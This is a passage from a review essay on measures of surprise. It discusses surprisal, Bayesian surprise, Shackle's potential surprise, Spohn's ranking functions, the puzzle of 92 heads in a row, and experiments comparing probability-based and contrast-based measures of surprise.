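Another solution is to put every possible outcome on the list. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, point out that this may work for a machine, whose designers can count each possible state of its sensors as an outcome. For a camera, the list would contain every possible frame, including some that show a brick in flight. But people don't usually remember scenes dot by dot. A list of frames also brings back the grouping problem, since someone still has to decide which frames count as "a brick came in".

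A better defence is that people have expectations they have never put into words. Baras and Na'aman walk to their office through a botanical garden, past an arbutus tree. Even on days when they are thinking about philosophy, they would say without hesitation that they expect the tree to be there. They had never thought of a pink elephant in the garden, but they argue that they implicitly expected there not to be one. Barto and colleagues report a similar idea from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who held that adults can always relate a new experience to familiar ones. For example, someone who meets the tallest man she has ever seen can still place him on a scale of height.

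Macedo and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. When their program detects a building with a round window it had not predicted, it uses its memory of earlier buildings to work out what it would have expected. It then assigns the outcome a probability after the fact.

Implicit expectations explain how the elephant can contradict something a person believed, but they don't provide a precise credence. Baras and Na'aman would have denied that an elephant was round the corner, but their credence that one was there could have been one in a million (19.9 bits) or one in a trillion (39.9 bits). Asking them afterwards may not help, because seeing the elephant could change what they think they would have said. Baras and Na'aman allow in a footnote that a person may have no expectation, even an implicit one, about some facts.

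Memory also has gaps. If the program remembers 100 buildings and all of them have façades, the frequency of buildings without one is zero, so the surprisal of seeing one is infinite. Laplace's remedy is to add one imaginary case of each kind before calculating the frequency. The probability is then 1/102 and the surprisal 6.67 bits. But this works only if the program already has a category for buildings without façades.

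A person can add a catch-all category, "something else", for outcomes that fit no other category, and give it a small credence such as 0.001. A brick then has a finite surprisal of at least 9.97 bits. If we treat "something else" as the outcome, the brick and the elephant both have exactly 9.97 bits. Separating them would require dividing the 0.001 among possibilities that the person has not thought of. Adding the catch-all also makes every listed outcome slightly less probable, because credences must sum to 1. The economist G. L. S. Shackle avoided this by using degrees of potential surprise, which need not sum to any fixed total. Boardman (2026), in *The surprise account of modal knowledge acquisition*, describes potential surprise as roughly a reaction of disbelief to something one supposes rather than learns.

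A catch-all is more troublesome among hypotheses than among outcomes, because it has no definite likelihood. Suppose the observer of the ten coin tosses has a credence of 0.989 that the coin is fair, 0.01 that it is double-headed, and 0.001 that something else is going on. Her Bayesian surprise at HTTHTHHTHT depends on how probable that sequence is if something else is going on. If it is as probable as with a fair coin, her surprise is 0.0145 bits, and if it is certain, 4.08 bits. She can't choose between these figures without specifying what else might be going on, which would replace the catch-all with a specific hypothesis.

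Statisticians have methods that let the number of categories grow as data arrive, and Barto and colleagues mention these among ways to detect novelty. In a common version, the probability that the next item belongs to a new category is 1/(n + 1) after n items. This gives a probability for "something new", but the statistician must still specify in advance what new categories may look like. In *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019) use the brick as an objection to Bayesian surprise. They also quote Baldi and Itti, who admit that a learner can realise its whole class of models is unsatisfactory by a process that has "so far eluded precise formalizations".

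### Credences that do not fit together

All these measures assume that a person's credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. The forecaster's credences would be incoherent if she said 0.01 when asked about rain but 0.8 when asked about a dry day, which implies 0.2 for rain. If it then rained, the surprisal would be 6.64 bits based on her first answer and 2.32 bits based on her second.

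Incoherent credences can also make a more specific event less surprising than a general one that includes it. Someone might have a credence of 0.02 in a deadly flood in North America next year, but 0.03 in a deadly flood there caused by a Californian earthquake, perhaps because the earthquake makes the flood easier to picture. The flood has a surprisal of 5.64 bits, and the flood with its cause has only 5.06 bits. By additivity, learning the cause after learning of the flood must contribute −0.58 bits, as if the earthquake had a probability of 1.5 given the flood.

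Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction effect. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* defends many such judgments on the grounds that people learn from uncertain outcomes. If the person revises her view of the world when she hears about the earthquake, her two credences may belong to different states of mind, each coherent. She would then have made no mistake, but a researcher would still have to decide which state of mind to use when computing her surprise.

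Other measures fail in different ways when an agent's credences don't add up to 1. If a voter gives each of three candidates a credence of 0.5, Weaver's index is 1.5 whoever wins, so every result is more surprising than she should have expected. The contrast measure avoids this problem because it gives each result a surprise of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Bayesian surprise can become negative. If someone starts with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 in two hypotheses and carelessly ends with 0.5 and 0.4, their Bayesian surprise is −0.13 bits.

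People may also make different assumptions when they predict an observation than when they learn from it. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite experiments in which the environment could change without warning. Participants did not seem to allow for a change when they predicted the next observation, but they did when they revised their beliefs. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore define two versions of surprisal, one for predictions that allow for a change and one for predictions that do not. In the earlier example, where a friend may have swapped the coin, tails has a surprisal of 4.36 bits if the observer's prediction allowed for a swap and 4.50 bits if it did not. The gap is small because a swap had only a 1% chance. With a 50% chance, the figures would be 1.89 and 4.50 bits.

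The obvious repair is to replace incoherent credences with nearby coherent ones, which can be done in several ways. For the forecaster, we could divide both credences by their total, 0.81, which gives rain a probability of 0.012 and a surprisal of 6.34 bits. Or we could choose the coherent pair closest to hers in squared distance, which gives rain a probability of 0.105 and a surprisal of 3.25 bits. Both methods are reasonable, and her answers give us no reason to prefer either.

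### Surprising theorems

Coherence is especially demanding in mathematics. The Fibonacci numbers start with 1 and 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Baras and Na'aman point out that if we write each number one decimal place further to the right than the last and add them all up, we get exactly 1/89:

0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 + … = 1/89.

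If S is the sum, then 100S is 1 + 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.003 + 0.0005 + …. Adding 10S and S gives the same series without the 1, because each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. So 100S − 10S − S = 1, which means 89S = 1.

People can find a theorem surprising when they first learn it. But standard probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1, so its surprisal is zero. Bayesian surprise is also zero, since a person who was already certain of the theorem has nothing to revise. To be coherent, a person must be certain of every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

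One reply is that "probability" here should mean how far a person is justified in expecting something. Baras and Na'aman answer that if the word means only this, the disagreement is verbal. But they add that even people who use probability in an epistemic sense generally want it to obey the standard axioms, which raise the same problem again, so they speak of expectations instead. It seems right that someone who isn't logically omniscient can fittingly fail to expect the result. Mathematical training changes what it is fitting to expect, so the same theorem may merit less surprise from a number theorist.

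In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested keeping probabilities but requiring a person to be certain only of the logical truths she knows to be true. Until she has seen the proof that the sum is 1/89, it may be possible *for her* that it is not. If her credence in the theorem is 0.001, its surprisal is 9.97 bits, which is much closer to how people react than the 0 bits that certainty would give.

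This repair raises the question of what she knows. Somebody who can subtract and knows how the Fibonacci numbers are defined has nearly everything the proof uses. If she had to be certain of everything that follows from what she knows, she would have to be logically omniscient after all. But if what she knows placed no constraint on her other credences, her credences in closely connected claims could be as badly matched as the forecaster's were. A measure based on Hacking's proposal needs a requirement between these extremes, and it will probably have to differ for people with different training.

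I. J. Good, who generalised Weaver's index, wrote about "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thinking alone. Suppose a chess player glances at a position and gives a credence of 0.02 to White having a forced win. After ten minutes she has found most of the winning line, and her credence is 0.4. A minute later she finds the last move and is certain. She has observed nothing new, yet the discovery has a surprisal of 5.64 bits by her first credence and 1.32 bits by her second. Dynamic probabilities therefore allow reasoning to be surprising, but the amount of surprise depends on when we ask for her credence. This may be true to life, because a theorem that astonishes someone who reads only the statement may seem natural to someone who has followed the proof.

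### The sum behind a single probability

Even surprisal can be expensive to compute. With hypotheses h₁ to hₙ, the probability of an outcome is

P(outcome) = P(h₁) × P(outcome | h₁) + P(h₂) × P(outcome | h₂) + … + P(hₙ) × P(outcome | hₙ).

Modirshanechi and colleagues give the same formula with an integral for hypotheses on a continuous scale. The voter who wondered about the polls had to add only two terms. But whether Mary's colleague Bill walks into her office may depend on whether his conference went ahead, whether he caught his flight, whether he fell ill, and so on. If 30 such yes-or-no facts matter and any combination is possible, the sum has 2^30 terms, or more than a billion. With 50 facts, adding a million terms a second would take about 36 years, yet Mary is surprised at once.

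Sometimes a person can get the exact answer without considering every possibility. If an environment may change before any observation after the first, there are 2^29 possible histories of changes by the 30th observation, or about 537 million. But if observations from before a change don't help predict those after it, the person only needs to consider when the latest change occurred, which leaves 30 possibilities.

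Some continuous problems also have an easy solution. Barto and colleagues mention the Kalman filter, which stores only a best estimate and its uncertainty, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of each prediction error. Suppose someone estimates that it is 10 degrees outside, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and a thermometer with an equally large error reads 16. She moves her estimate halfway, to 13, and her standard deviation falls to 1.4 degrees. When the uncertainties follow bell curves, the full Bayesian calculation gives the same result, and her Bayesian surprise is 1.76 bits.

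For problems without such a short cut, the usual defence is that people approximate. Modirshanechi and colleagues' framework allows either exact or approximate inference. Approximation makes the demand more realistic, but the approximation someone uses can matter more than the measure. The coin observer, who began with a credence of 0.01 that the coin was double-headed, could save effort by ignoring trick coins until something seemed wrong. Ten heads would then have a surprisal of 10 bits instead of 6.51, and her Bayesian surprise would be zero instead of 5.63 bits. To predict her reaction, a researcher would need to know which short cut she takes.

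Measures that don't need a list of hypotheses can be even harder to compute. Maguire and colleagues propose randomness deficiency, which depends on the length of an outcome's shortest possible description. No program can find that length for every outcome, so in their study they use a simple compression scheme for lottery numbers instead.

### Behaving as if

Defenders of Bayesian models may reply that they claim only that people react "as if" they had done the calculation, not that Mary actually adds up a billion terms. Similarly, someone who catches a ball ends up where the equations of motion predict it will land, but she needn't know any physics.

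The reply is most convincing when there is a plausible way to get the result without the calculation. Barto and colleagues discuss the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal learning, in which an animal's expectation moves a small fraction of the way towards what happens. Suppose food follows a bell 70% of the time and the expectation moves a tenth of the way each time. Starting from 0.7, it rises to 0.73 when food comes and falls to 0.63 when it doesn't, and over many trials it stays around 0.7. The animal has a good substitute for a credence of 0.7 without counting anything or searching its memory, because its current expectation already sums up its past experience.

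An "as if" reading therefore answers the objection that these measures require too much computation fairly well. It doesn't help where a measure gives the wrong result. A man who reacted to the brick as if its surprisal were infinite would have to be more surprised by it than by anything he had given even the smallest credence. A reader who reacted to the Fibonacci fact as if she were logically omniscient wouldn't be surprised at all. Someone who wants a measure for ideal reasoners may accept zero surprise here, but it is a false prediction about real readers, however the brain works.

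The "as if" reading also makes it easier to explain any reaction by assuming beliefs that fit it. If a researcher doesn't have to show that a voter holds any hypotheses about the polls, he can assign her the first voter's hypotheses when she reports great surprise and the second voter's when she reports none. To test the model, he has to fix the hypotheses before he learns how surprised she was.

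## Can surprise be measured without probabilities?

The measures described so far start from credences that add up to 1. The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought that people facing an important decision often have no such credences. In his 1949 book *Expectation in Economics*, he described their uncertainty by how surprised they would be if something happened, which he called potential surprise. Earl and Littleboy (2014), in *Potential Surprise and Choice*, recall that the book boldly rejected using probabilities to weigh possible outcomes and made him a star for a time.

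Suppose a woman is deciding whether to open a bakery. She can imagine making a living by selling to neighbours, nearby offices or local restaurants. But once she opens, a rival may cut its prices, a landlord may raise the rent, and each will respond to what the others do. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, explains that Shackle called such decisions "crucial experiments" because making them destroys the circumstances in which they were made. Her decision removes some possibilities and creates others, so she can't list them all beforehand.

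She could add "something else" to her list, an entry Shackle called a residual hypothesis. Suppose she gives the neighbours 0.5, the offices 0.3, the restaurants 0.15 and the residual 0.05. Then she thinks of two more possibilities, supplying a hospital and selling through a delivery firm, and 0.1 seems right for each. The residual supplies only 0.05 of the 0.2 she needs, so she has to take the other 0.15 from the neighbours, offices and restaurants, although she has learned nothing new about them. Derbyshire notes that people tend to give a residual too little probability. A larger one would help, but she has no way of knowing how large to make it. Shackle considered it an "insidious fallacy" to think that a residual solves the problem by itself.

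### Shackle's scale

Potential surprise runs from zero, for something that would not surprise a person at all, to a maximum for something she considers impossible. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, sets the maximum at 1 and states the rules for a degree of potential surprise y as follows:

- y = 0 for the claim that one of all the possibilities will come about;
- y = 1 for a contradiction;
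- y(A or B) = the smaller of y(A) and y(B).

A disjunction ("A or B") is therefore as surprising as its least surprising member. If a hospital order would surprise the baker by 0.6 and a delivery deal by 0.2, then "a hospital order or a delivery deal" would surprise her by 0.2. This also means a claim and its negation can't both be surprising. One of them must be true, so the smaller of their degrees of surprise must be zero.

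Any number of rival possibilities can have zero potential surprise at once. When the baker thinks of the hospital, she can give it whatever degree seems right without changing the others. This is an advantage over probabilities, but it doesn't tell her which degree to choose. She may give "something else" a potential surprise of zero, since she would hardly be surprised if something unforeseen happened. "Something else" includes a brick through the window, but the rule for disjunctions allows the brick any degree from zero to 1, as long as some other unforeseen event has zero. She still has to think of the brick before she can say how surprising it would be.

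Shackle seems mostly to have meant his theory as a description of how people think. According to *Potential surprise* (2010), he introduced the idea to explain how expectations control decisions, including investors' decisions. He also proposed to measure potential surprise by the smallest differences in anticipated surprise that a person can notice, which makes sense only if there is a feeling to measure. Spohn finds this procedure rudimentary and thinks it yields only a ranking. The baker could say that a hospital order would surprise her more than a delivery deal, but not that it would surprise her three times as much. Spohn adds that Shackle sometimes seems to argue from what consistent beliefs require, but often appeals to "alleged laws about the feeling of surprise".

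If these laws describe feelings, they could be false. Boardman, who also treats potential surprise as a real reaction, gives the example of an urn with 10 red, 40 black and 50 yellow marbles. Supposing that the next marble is red calls for moderate surprise, black for a little and yellow for none. By Shackle's rule, "red or black" is as surprising as black, so it is a little surprising. But half the marbles are red or black, so "red or black" is exactly as likely as yellow, which is not surprising at all.

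The problem gets worse if the 50 marbles that aren't yellow all have different colours. Drawing the only turquoise marble might be quite surprising. If drawing each of the other 49 colours is equally surprising, then drawing a marble that isn't yellow is just as surprising, even though it happens half the time.

Shackle accepted probabilities for some kinds of uncertainty and meant potential surprise for the rest. Urns presumably belong to the first kind and bakeries to the second. This distinction protects his rule from the example, but it also means that potential surprise can't replace surprisal everywhere.

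### Spohn's ranking functions

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at the same rule for disjunctions while working on a different problem, how a rational person should change her beliefs repeatedly. He noticed only later that Shackle had used it. A ranking function gives each claim A a rank κ(A), which is a whole number or infinity and measures how firmly the person disbelieves A. A rank above zero means that she takes A to be false. If A and its negation both have rank zero, she is undecided. The main rules are:

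- κ(A or B) = the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B);
- κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A), as long as κ(A) is finite;
- κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B | A).

Here κ(B | A) is a conditional rank, the degree to which she disbelieves B assuming A is true. The third rule is the second one rearranged. If A and B are independent, assuming A doesn't change the rank of B, so κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B).

Spohn points out that one can translate nearly any theorem about probabilities into one about ranks by replacing adding probabilities with taking the smallest rank, multiplying with adding ranks, and dividing with subtracting them. Shackle never settled on a rule for "A and B". In 1961 he considered one like Spohn's and rejected it, perhaps because adding degrees of surprise makes no sense if they only give an order.

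Spohn argues that a rational person's beliefs should be consistent, including the beliefs she would hold on various assumptions, and that his rules amount to this requirement. He doesn't base them on feelings, so ranks are normative in a way that Shackle's degrees mostly weren't. Ranks also come with a better method of measurement. A researcher can work out all of a person's ranks, except for the unit, by asking what she believes after various changes of belief. But since the unit is arbitrary, there is no obvious way to tell whether a rank of 5 means the same for two people. That is a drawback in a measure of surprise, because psychologists often want to know which of two people is more surprised.

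### How ranks add up

Suppose a museum has 50 alarms, and each has a 0.02 chance of failing tonight, independently of the others. The curator believes each alarm will work, and her disbelief that it will fail has rank 1. If her ranks are also independent, they compare with surprisal as follows.

| What happens tonight | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The north alarm fails | 0.02 | 5.64 | 1 |
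| The north and south alarms both fail | 0.0004 | 11.29 | 2 |
| At least one of the 50 fails | 0.636 | 0.65 | 1 |
| None of the 50 fails | 0.364 | 1.46 | 0 |

Both measures double when a second alarm also fails. If the two alarms shared a power supply, the curator might give the south alarm's failure a rank of zero, given that the north alarm had failed. The rank of both failing would then be 1 + 0 = 1, so both failing would be no more surprising than one failing.

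The measures disagree about the 50 alarms taken together. The small probabilities of individual failures add up, so it is more likely than not that at least one alarm fails. Ranks don't combine this way across a disjunction, so the curator disbelieves "at least one fails" as firmly as "the north alarm fails". By her ranks, she should be surprised if any alarm fails during the night and unsurprised if none does, even though a failure is more probable.

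Reading ranks as orders of magnitude of probability conflicts with the rule for disjunctions. If a probability of about 1/100 has rank 1 and one of about 1/10,000 has rank 2, a hundred outcomes of rank 1 could have a total probability of 1, which has rank 0, but the rule gives their disjunction rank 1. Spohn says that the translation works perfectly only if each step up in rank makes a claim *infinitely* less probable. He rejects that reading because people are much less sure than that of most things they believe. He would bet his life on something with a probability infinitely close to 1, but not on most of his beliefs.

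Ranks handle the Robinsons' lottery win much better. Some ticket has to win, so at least one must have rank zero. If a stranger has no reason to rank any ticket above another, they all have rank zero, and no winner is surprising. But equal ranks also make a win by the stranger's sister unsurprising. If the curator likewise gives every alarm failure rank zero, she is no longer surprised when an alarm fails somewhere, but she also isn't surprised when half of them fail at once.

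### Ninety-two heads in a row

In the opening scene of Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, the title characters bet on coin tosses and see 92 heads in a row. Guildenstern proposes several unsettling explanations, then reflects that each coin is as likely to land heads as tails, so no single head should surprise anyone. Martin Smith (2017), in *Why throwing 92 heads in a row is not surprising*, argues that Guildenstern is right and that the whole run isn't surprising either.

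His argument rests on what he calls the conjunction principle. If two independent events would each be unsurprising, then it would be unsurprising for both to happen. A head on the first toss is unsurprising, and so is a head on the second, so two heads are unsurprising. The third toss is independent of the first two, so three heads are also unsurprising, and repeating this step 89 more times leads to the conclusion that 92 heads are unsurprising.

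Surprisal doesn't support this conclusion. Each head has 1 bit of surprisal, so the run of 92 heads has 92 bits, and its probability is about 1 in 5 billion billion billion. If "unsurprising" means "less than 5 bits", the principle fails at the fifth head.

With ranks, however, the principle follows at once if "unsurprising" means "having rank zero". For two independent events of rank zero,

κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B) = 0 + 0 = 0.

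Baras and Na'aman report Smith's point that the principle follows from Shackle's work as well as Spohn's. Shackle didn't settle whether a conjunction's degree of surprise is the sum of its two parts' degrees or the larger of them, but this matters little here, because both rules give zero when both degrees are zero.

A single head must also have rank zero if the coin is fair. Either heads or tails will come up, so at least one of them has rank zero, and there is no reason to rank the other higher. A run of 92 heads therefore has rank zero, as does every other sequence of 92 tosses.

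Spohn mentions a stricter notion of disbelief that ignores ranks up to some threshold, but it doesn't make 92 heads surprising. Each head has rank 0, and 92 zeros add up to 0, which doesn't exceed any threshold. The stricter notion does make the conjunction principle fail. With a threshold of 1, one alarm's failure in the museum would be unsurprising, but the failure of two particular alarms, with rank 2, would be surprising.

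Someone could instead give the run a positive rank and deny that the ranks of the tosses are independent. By the rule for conjunctions, the rank of the run is the sum of 92 terms: the rank of a head on the first toss, the rank of a head on the second assuming a head on the first, and so on. If the sum is above zero, at least one of the terms is. So at some point in the run, a person with these ranks disbelieves that the next toss will land heads and therefore expects tails, which is the gambler's fallacy. In ranking theory, then, a person can be surprised by 92 heads only if she is prepared to commit the fallacy at least once. Some people do commit it, but the run would surely still astonish a person who knows better.

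### Rejecting the principle

Smith claims that surprise at the run would be irrational, not that nobody would feel it. Baras and Na'aman dispute this normative claim and reject the conjunction principle for two reasons.

They argue first that expectations behave in many ways like probabilities. A person can expect heads as much as tails on each toss, but that doesn't mean she expects 92 heads in a row as much as she expects anything else. Each toss doubles the number of possible sequences, and only one of them is all heads.

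This shows that the principle is false if "unsurprising" means "not unexpected", but it doesn't show that 92 heads are special. The same reasoning applies to any messy sequence of 92 tosses, which is just as unexpected but doesn't surprise them. Their other reason, that events can be insignificant individually but very significant together, does separate the two cases. In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, it means little that Elizabeth Bennet is at a certain ball, or that Mr Darcy is, but it matters a great deal that both are there, because otherwise they would never have met and fallen in love. Likewise, a long run of heads may matter even though no single head does.

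The example is a convincing objection to the general principle, but it less clearly applies to coins, where nobody's life depends on the run. Baras and Na'aman count the long run as significant because it is aesthetically striking. Someone who doubts that the run is significant could still accept their point about expectations, but would need another explanation of why messy sequences don't surprise people.

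They also reject another of Smith's premises, that surprise at an event is rational if and only if the event requires investigation and explanation. If we know the coins are fair, the run is a coincidence and there is nothing to investigate. Their lottery winner is a counterexample to this premise too, because her surprise is fitting even though she knows the draw was fair.

### Doubting the coin

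Other critics think the run of 92 heads would be surprising because it would destroy the belief that the coin is fair. Ohene (2021) argues in *A Puzzle About Information, Probability and Surprise* that this happens even to someone who *knew* beforehand that the process was fair. If her initial confidence was within reasonable limits, the run makes it practically certain that something is wrong, so she no longer knows that the coin is fair and her surprise is warranted.

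The calculation supports Ohene. A double-headed coin is 2^92 times as likely as a fair one to produce the run. If she considered only these two possibilities and gave the double-headed coin a prior probability of just one in a trillion trillion, her posterior probability for it would still be 0.9998. A sequence containing both heads and tails would lower that posterior to zero.

A blog post, *How surprising is it to throw 92 heads in a row?* (2017), makes a similar objection using a bell curve of credences about the coin's bias, centred on an even chance. It claims that unless the curve is absurdly narrow, 92 heads will move its peak close to certain heads, while a sequence with 46 heads will at most make it a little narrower. This overstates the effect, since the peak of a curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves only from 0.5 to about 0.52. The run damages the belief in fairness so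 much because of a separate credence, however small, that the coin is a trick coin.

Ranks behave very differently. Suppose the observer believes that the coin is fair and disbelieves with rank 5 that it is double-headed. The run has rank zero if the coin is fair, so it has rank zero overall. The rank of "double-headed, and 92 heads" is 5 + 0 = 5. After seeing the run, she therefore disbelieves that the coin is double-headed with rank

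κ(double-headed | 92 heads) = 5 − 0 = 5,

exactly as before. The result would be the same after a million heads. A single tail would rule out the double-headed coin, but no number of heads could ever count in its favour. This seems a worse problem than the lack of surprise, since any sensible person would have started to inspect the coin long before the 92nd toss.

Spohn could reply that coins should be handled with probabilities. He admits that he doesn't know how ranks and probabilities are related, and recommends developing the two theories separately until somebody finds out. But he holds that both apply to every claim, so he can't exclude coins from his theory as easily as Shackle could.

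Smith also has a reply to critics who doubt that the coin is fair. His argument seems to assume throughout that the coins are known to be fair, and a person who stays certain of this has nothing to doubt. Baras and Na'aman grant that such certainty is possible in an imaginary case, but never in real life. Ohene's argument therefore works well for Guildenstern, who has only ordinary reasons to trust his coins, but it doesn't answer the imaginary case. That answer has to come from critics like Baras and Na'aman, who reject the conjunction principle.

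### Belief before the toss

Smith, in *Justification, Normalcy and Randomness*, later approached the puzzle by asking what a person may justifiably believe before 100 fair coins land. He distinguishes three positions:

- the *lavish* stance, on which she may believe of every sequence that it won't come up;
- the *austere* stance, on which she may not believe this of any sequence;
- the *differential* stance, on which she may believe it of 100 heads but not of a messy sequence.

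The lavish stance fits the theory that a high enough probability justifies belief. Smith favours the austere stance, which fits his theory that a belief is justified if its falsity would require more explanation than its truth. No sequence of fair tosses requires more explanation than any other.

In a footnote, he connects these positions to surprise by adding the principle that an event ought to surprise a person if and only if she was justified beforehand in believing it would not happen. The lavish stance then implies that every sequence should be surprising, and the austere stance implies that none should. He concedes that the differential stance, on which 100 heads is surprising and a messy sequence isn't, may fit ordinary intuitions about surprise best.

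One of his two main arguments against the differential stance uses a lottery decided by 100 coin tosses, in which each ticket corresponds to one possible sequence. More than 90% of the sequences have between 42 and 58 heads, so a defender of the stance might say that a person can justifiably believe the result will fall in this range. Suppose that a player's ticket has 59 heads and her friend Bruce's has 58. If she is justified in believing that her ticket will lose but not that Bruce's will, it seems rational for her to pay him to swap. That would be foolish, because both tickets have exactly the same chance of winning.

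Smith's other argument is about how outcomes are described. Suppose she discovers that somebody has painted a yellow dot on the heads side of some coins and the tails side of the others. One messy sequence of heads and tails now shows 100 yellow dots. She seems to have as much reason to expect between 42 and 58 yellow dots as between 42 and 58 heads. So the discovery must either give her a new justified belief about how the coins will land or take away an old one, although the dots don't affect the tosses. If she finds dots of more colours, the beliefs can become inconsistent. Smith shows how to mark four coins with three colours so that whenever exactly two land heads, one of the colours shows on all four coins or on none.

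The philosophers Jeremy Goodman and Bernhard Salow have a version of the differential stance that predicts some of this. On their view, what a person is justified in believing depends on how she divides up the possibilities, which is determined by the question under discussion. If the question is how many heads there will be, she may believe that the number will be between 42 and 58. If somebody also asks about yellow dots, half of which are on heads sides, she may believe only that the number of heads will be between 40 and 60. Smith finds it hard to accept that irrelevant dots could make even this much difference.

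The austere stance also has a serious drawback. Before the toss, she can't justifiably believe that the number of heads will be anywhere near 50, only that it will be between 0 and 100. Smith concedes that the problem may extend to measurement, because random measurement errors behave much like coin tosses. A thermometer reading might then never justify a belief about the temperature.

Even if Smith is right about belief, his arguments have much less force when applied to surprise. A person can be astonished when 100 heads come up even if she never wanted to swap a lottery ticket that depended on them. She would also be astonished by 100 yellow dots if she knew about the dots, while someone who hadn't noticed them would see only an ordinary mix of heads and tails. The painted dots can easily change what surprises her, though it would be odd if they changed what she is justified in believing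 about the tosses. This is a reason to reject the principle in Smith's footnote. A person may reasonably be surprised by something she had no justification for ruling out. Her surprise can then be great even though the event's rank, which measures how firmly she had ruled it out, is zero.

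## What determines how surprised people say they are?

Finding out what surprises people, rather than what should surprise them, takes experiments. In most of these experiments, people read about an event and rate how surprised they would be if it happened, often on a scale from 1 ("not surprising") to 7 ("very surprising").

People usually rate less probable events as more surprising. In a study published in 2000, the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein gave people multiple-choice questions, asked how confident they were in their answers, and then told them the correct ones. He found a correlation of −0.78 between confidence and surprise (cited in Maguire and Maguire, 2009, *Investigating the Difference between Surprise and Probability Judgments*). *Calculated Feelings* (2023) reviews similar evidence, including findings that people are more surprised to win a gamble when the odds were worse,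 and that even children use probabilities to work out how surprised someone else will be.

These results fit surprisal, but they don't rule out measures that compare an outcome with its alternatives. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs outcomes that surprisal and those measures rank differently.

### Erik's race

Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren devised such a case in *Surprises: Low Probabilities or High Contrasts?* (2003). Participants read about Erik, who is running a 5,000-metre race with two laps to go. In one version, all the runners are in a single pack. In the other, Erik is second behind a lone leader, and everyone else is far behind. *Making Sense of Surprise* (Maguire, Maguire and Keane, 2011) reports that participants, on average, gave Erik a 14.1% chance of winning from the pack and a 37.4% chance from second place. Yet they said they would be slightly more surprised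 if he won from second place, rating their surprise 4.16 against 3.96 on a 5-point scale.

Surprisal ranks these two wins in the wrong order, at 2.83 bits for the win from the pack and 1.42 bits for the win from second place. Teigen and Keren proposed that an outcome is surprising "because something else was expected more strongly", which they called the contrast hypothesis. Erik has to beat a clear favourite when he is in second place, whereas nobody is much more likely to win than he is when he is in the pack. Teigen and Keren also tested other kinds of contrast, such as novelty and conceptual distance, and each time more contrast went with more surprise.

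The gap of 0.2 points is small, but even equal ratings would have counted against surprisal. Erik was more than twice as likely to win from second place, so surprisal predicts clearly lower ratings for a win from that position. A more serious limitation is that each experiment compared two versions of a single story. Teigen and Keren assumed that one version had more contrast than the other and did not measure the difference.

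### A formula for contrast

Macedo and colleagues put a number on contrast. They considered eight formulas, including 1 − p, surprisal, and several that give no surprise at all to an outcome whose probability is above some threshold. The one they came to favour is

contrast measure = log₂(1 + highest probability − probability of the outcome).

The highest probability is that of the most probable outcome on the list. If that outcome happens, both the difference and the surprise are zero. If a person was certain of one outcome and another happens, the result is log₂ 2, or 1. *Artificial Surprise* (2009), a later chapter by the same three researchers and two others, interprets the difference as how much the outcome's probability would have to rise for the outcome to be unsurprising. The added 1 only keeps the result between 0 and 1.

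The table compares the contrast measure with surprisal for choices between two outcomes and between a hundred.

| Choice | Probability of what happens | Highest probability | Surprisal (bits) | Contrast measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes, equally probable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Two outcomes, one a strong favourite | 0.01 | 0.99 | 6.64 | 0.986 |
| Two outcomes, one almost certain | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 13.29 | 0.9999 |
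| A hundred outcomes, equally probable | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0 |
| A hundred outcomes, one favourite | 0.005 | 0.505 | 7.64 | 0.585 |

An outcome with a probability of 0.01 has the same surprisal whether the alternative is one strong favourite or 99 equally likely outcomes, but the contrast measure gives it almost the maximum score in the first case and zero in the second. This matches most people's reactions to lotteries. However, the measure hardly distinguishes a 1-in-100 upset from a 1-in-10,000 upset. It also shares a weakness with Weaver's index. In the last row, the 99 outsiders together win 49.5% of the time, yet each of them scores 0.585, the same as an outcome with a probability of 0.25 in a choice between two.

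The contrast measure isn't additive either. Suppose two independent choices each have a favourite with a probability of 0.99, and both favourites lose. Treated as a single outcome, the double upset has a probability of 0.0001, while the most probable outcome, both favourites winning, has a probability of 0.9801. The difference is 0.98, the same as for one upset, so the second upset adds no surprise. *Artificial Surprise* avoids this by scoring each part of an event separately and adding the scores. An agent who is certain that a building is a hotel with a steep roof, and finds a home with a flat roof, has a surprise score of 1 + 1 = 2. The chapter calls this a simplifying assumption, because an agent who saw the flat roof first might already have guessed that the building was a home.

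To test the formulas, Macedo and colleagues gave ten people 20 short descriptions of elections and sports contests with two to four competitors. For some contests, participants first stated the probability of each outcome, then learned who had won and rated their surprise. For the others, they rated their surprise first. The researchers put each person's probabilities into the formulas and compared the results with that person's ratings.

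| Formula | Average correlation with ratings | Average error (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − probability of the outcome | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Highest probability − probability of the outcome | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Contrast measure, with the logarithm | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The measure 1 − p did badly mainly because participants were not surprised when the favourite won, even if the favourite was unlikely to win. When three candidates had probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, nobody was surprised by a victory for either of the first two, although its surprisal is 1.32 bits. This is good evidence that a measure of surprise should take the alternatives' probabilities into account. It is much weaker evidence for the logarithm, which never changes the score by more than 0.09. Macedo and colleagues also say they got the idea for the logarithmic version from this experiment's results, so its slightly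 better fit to those results is not an independent test.

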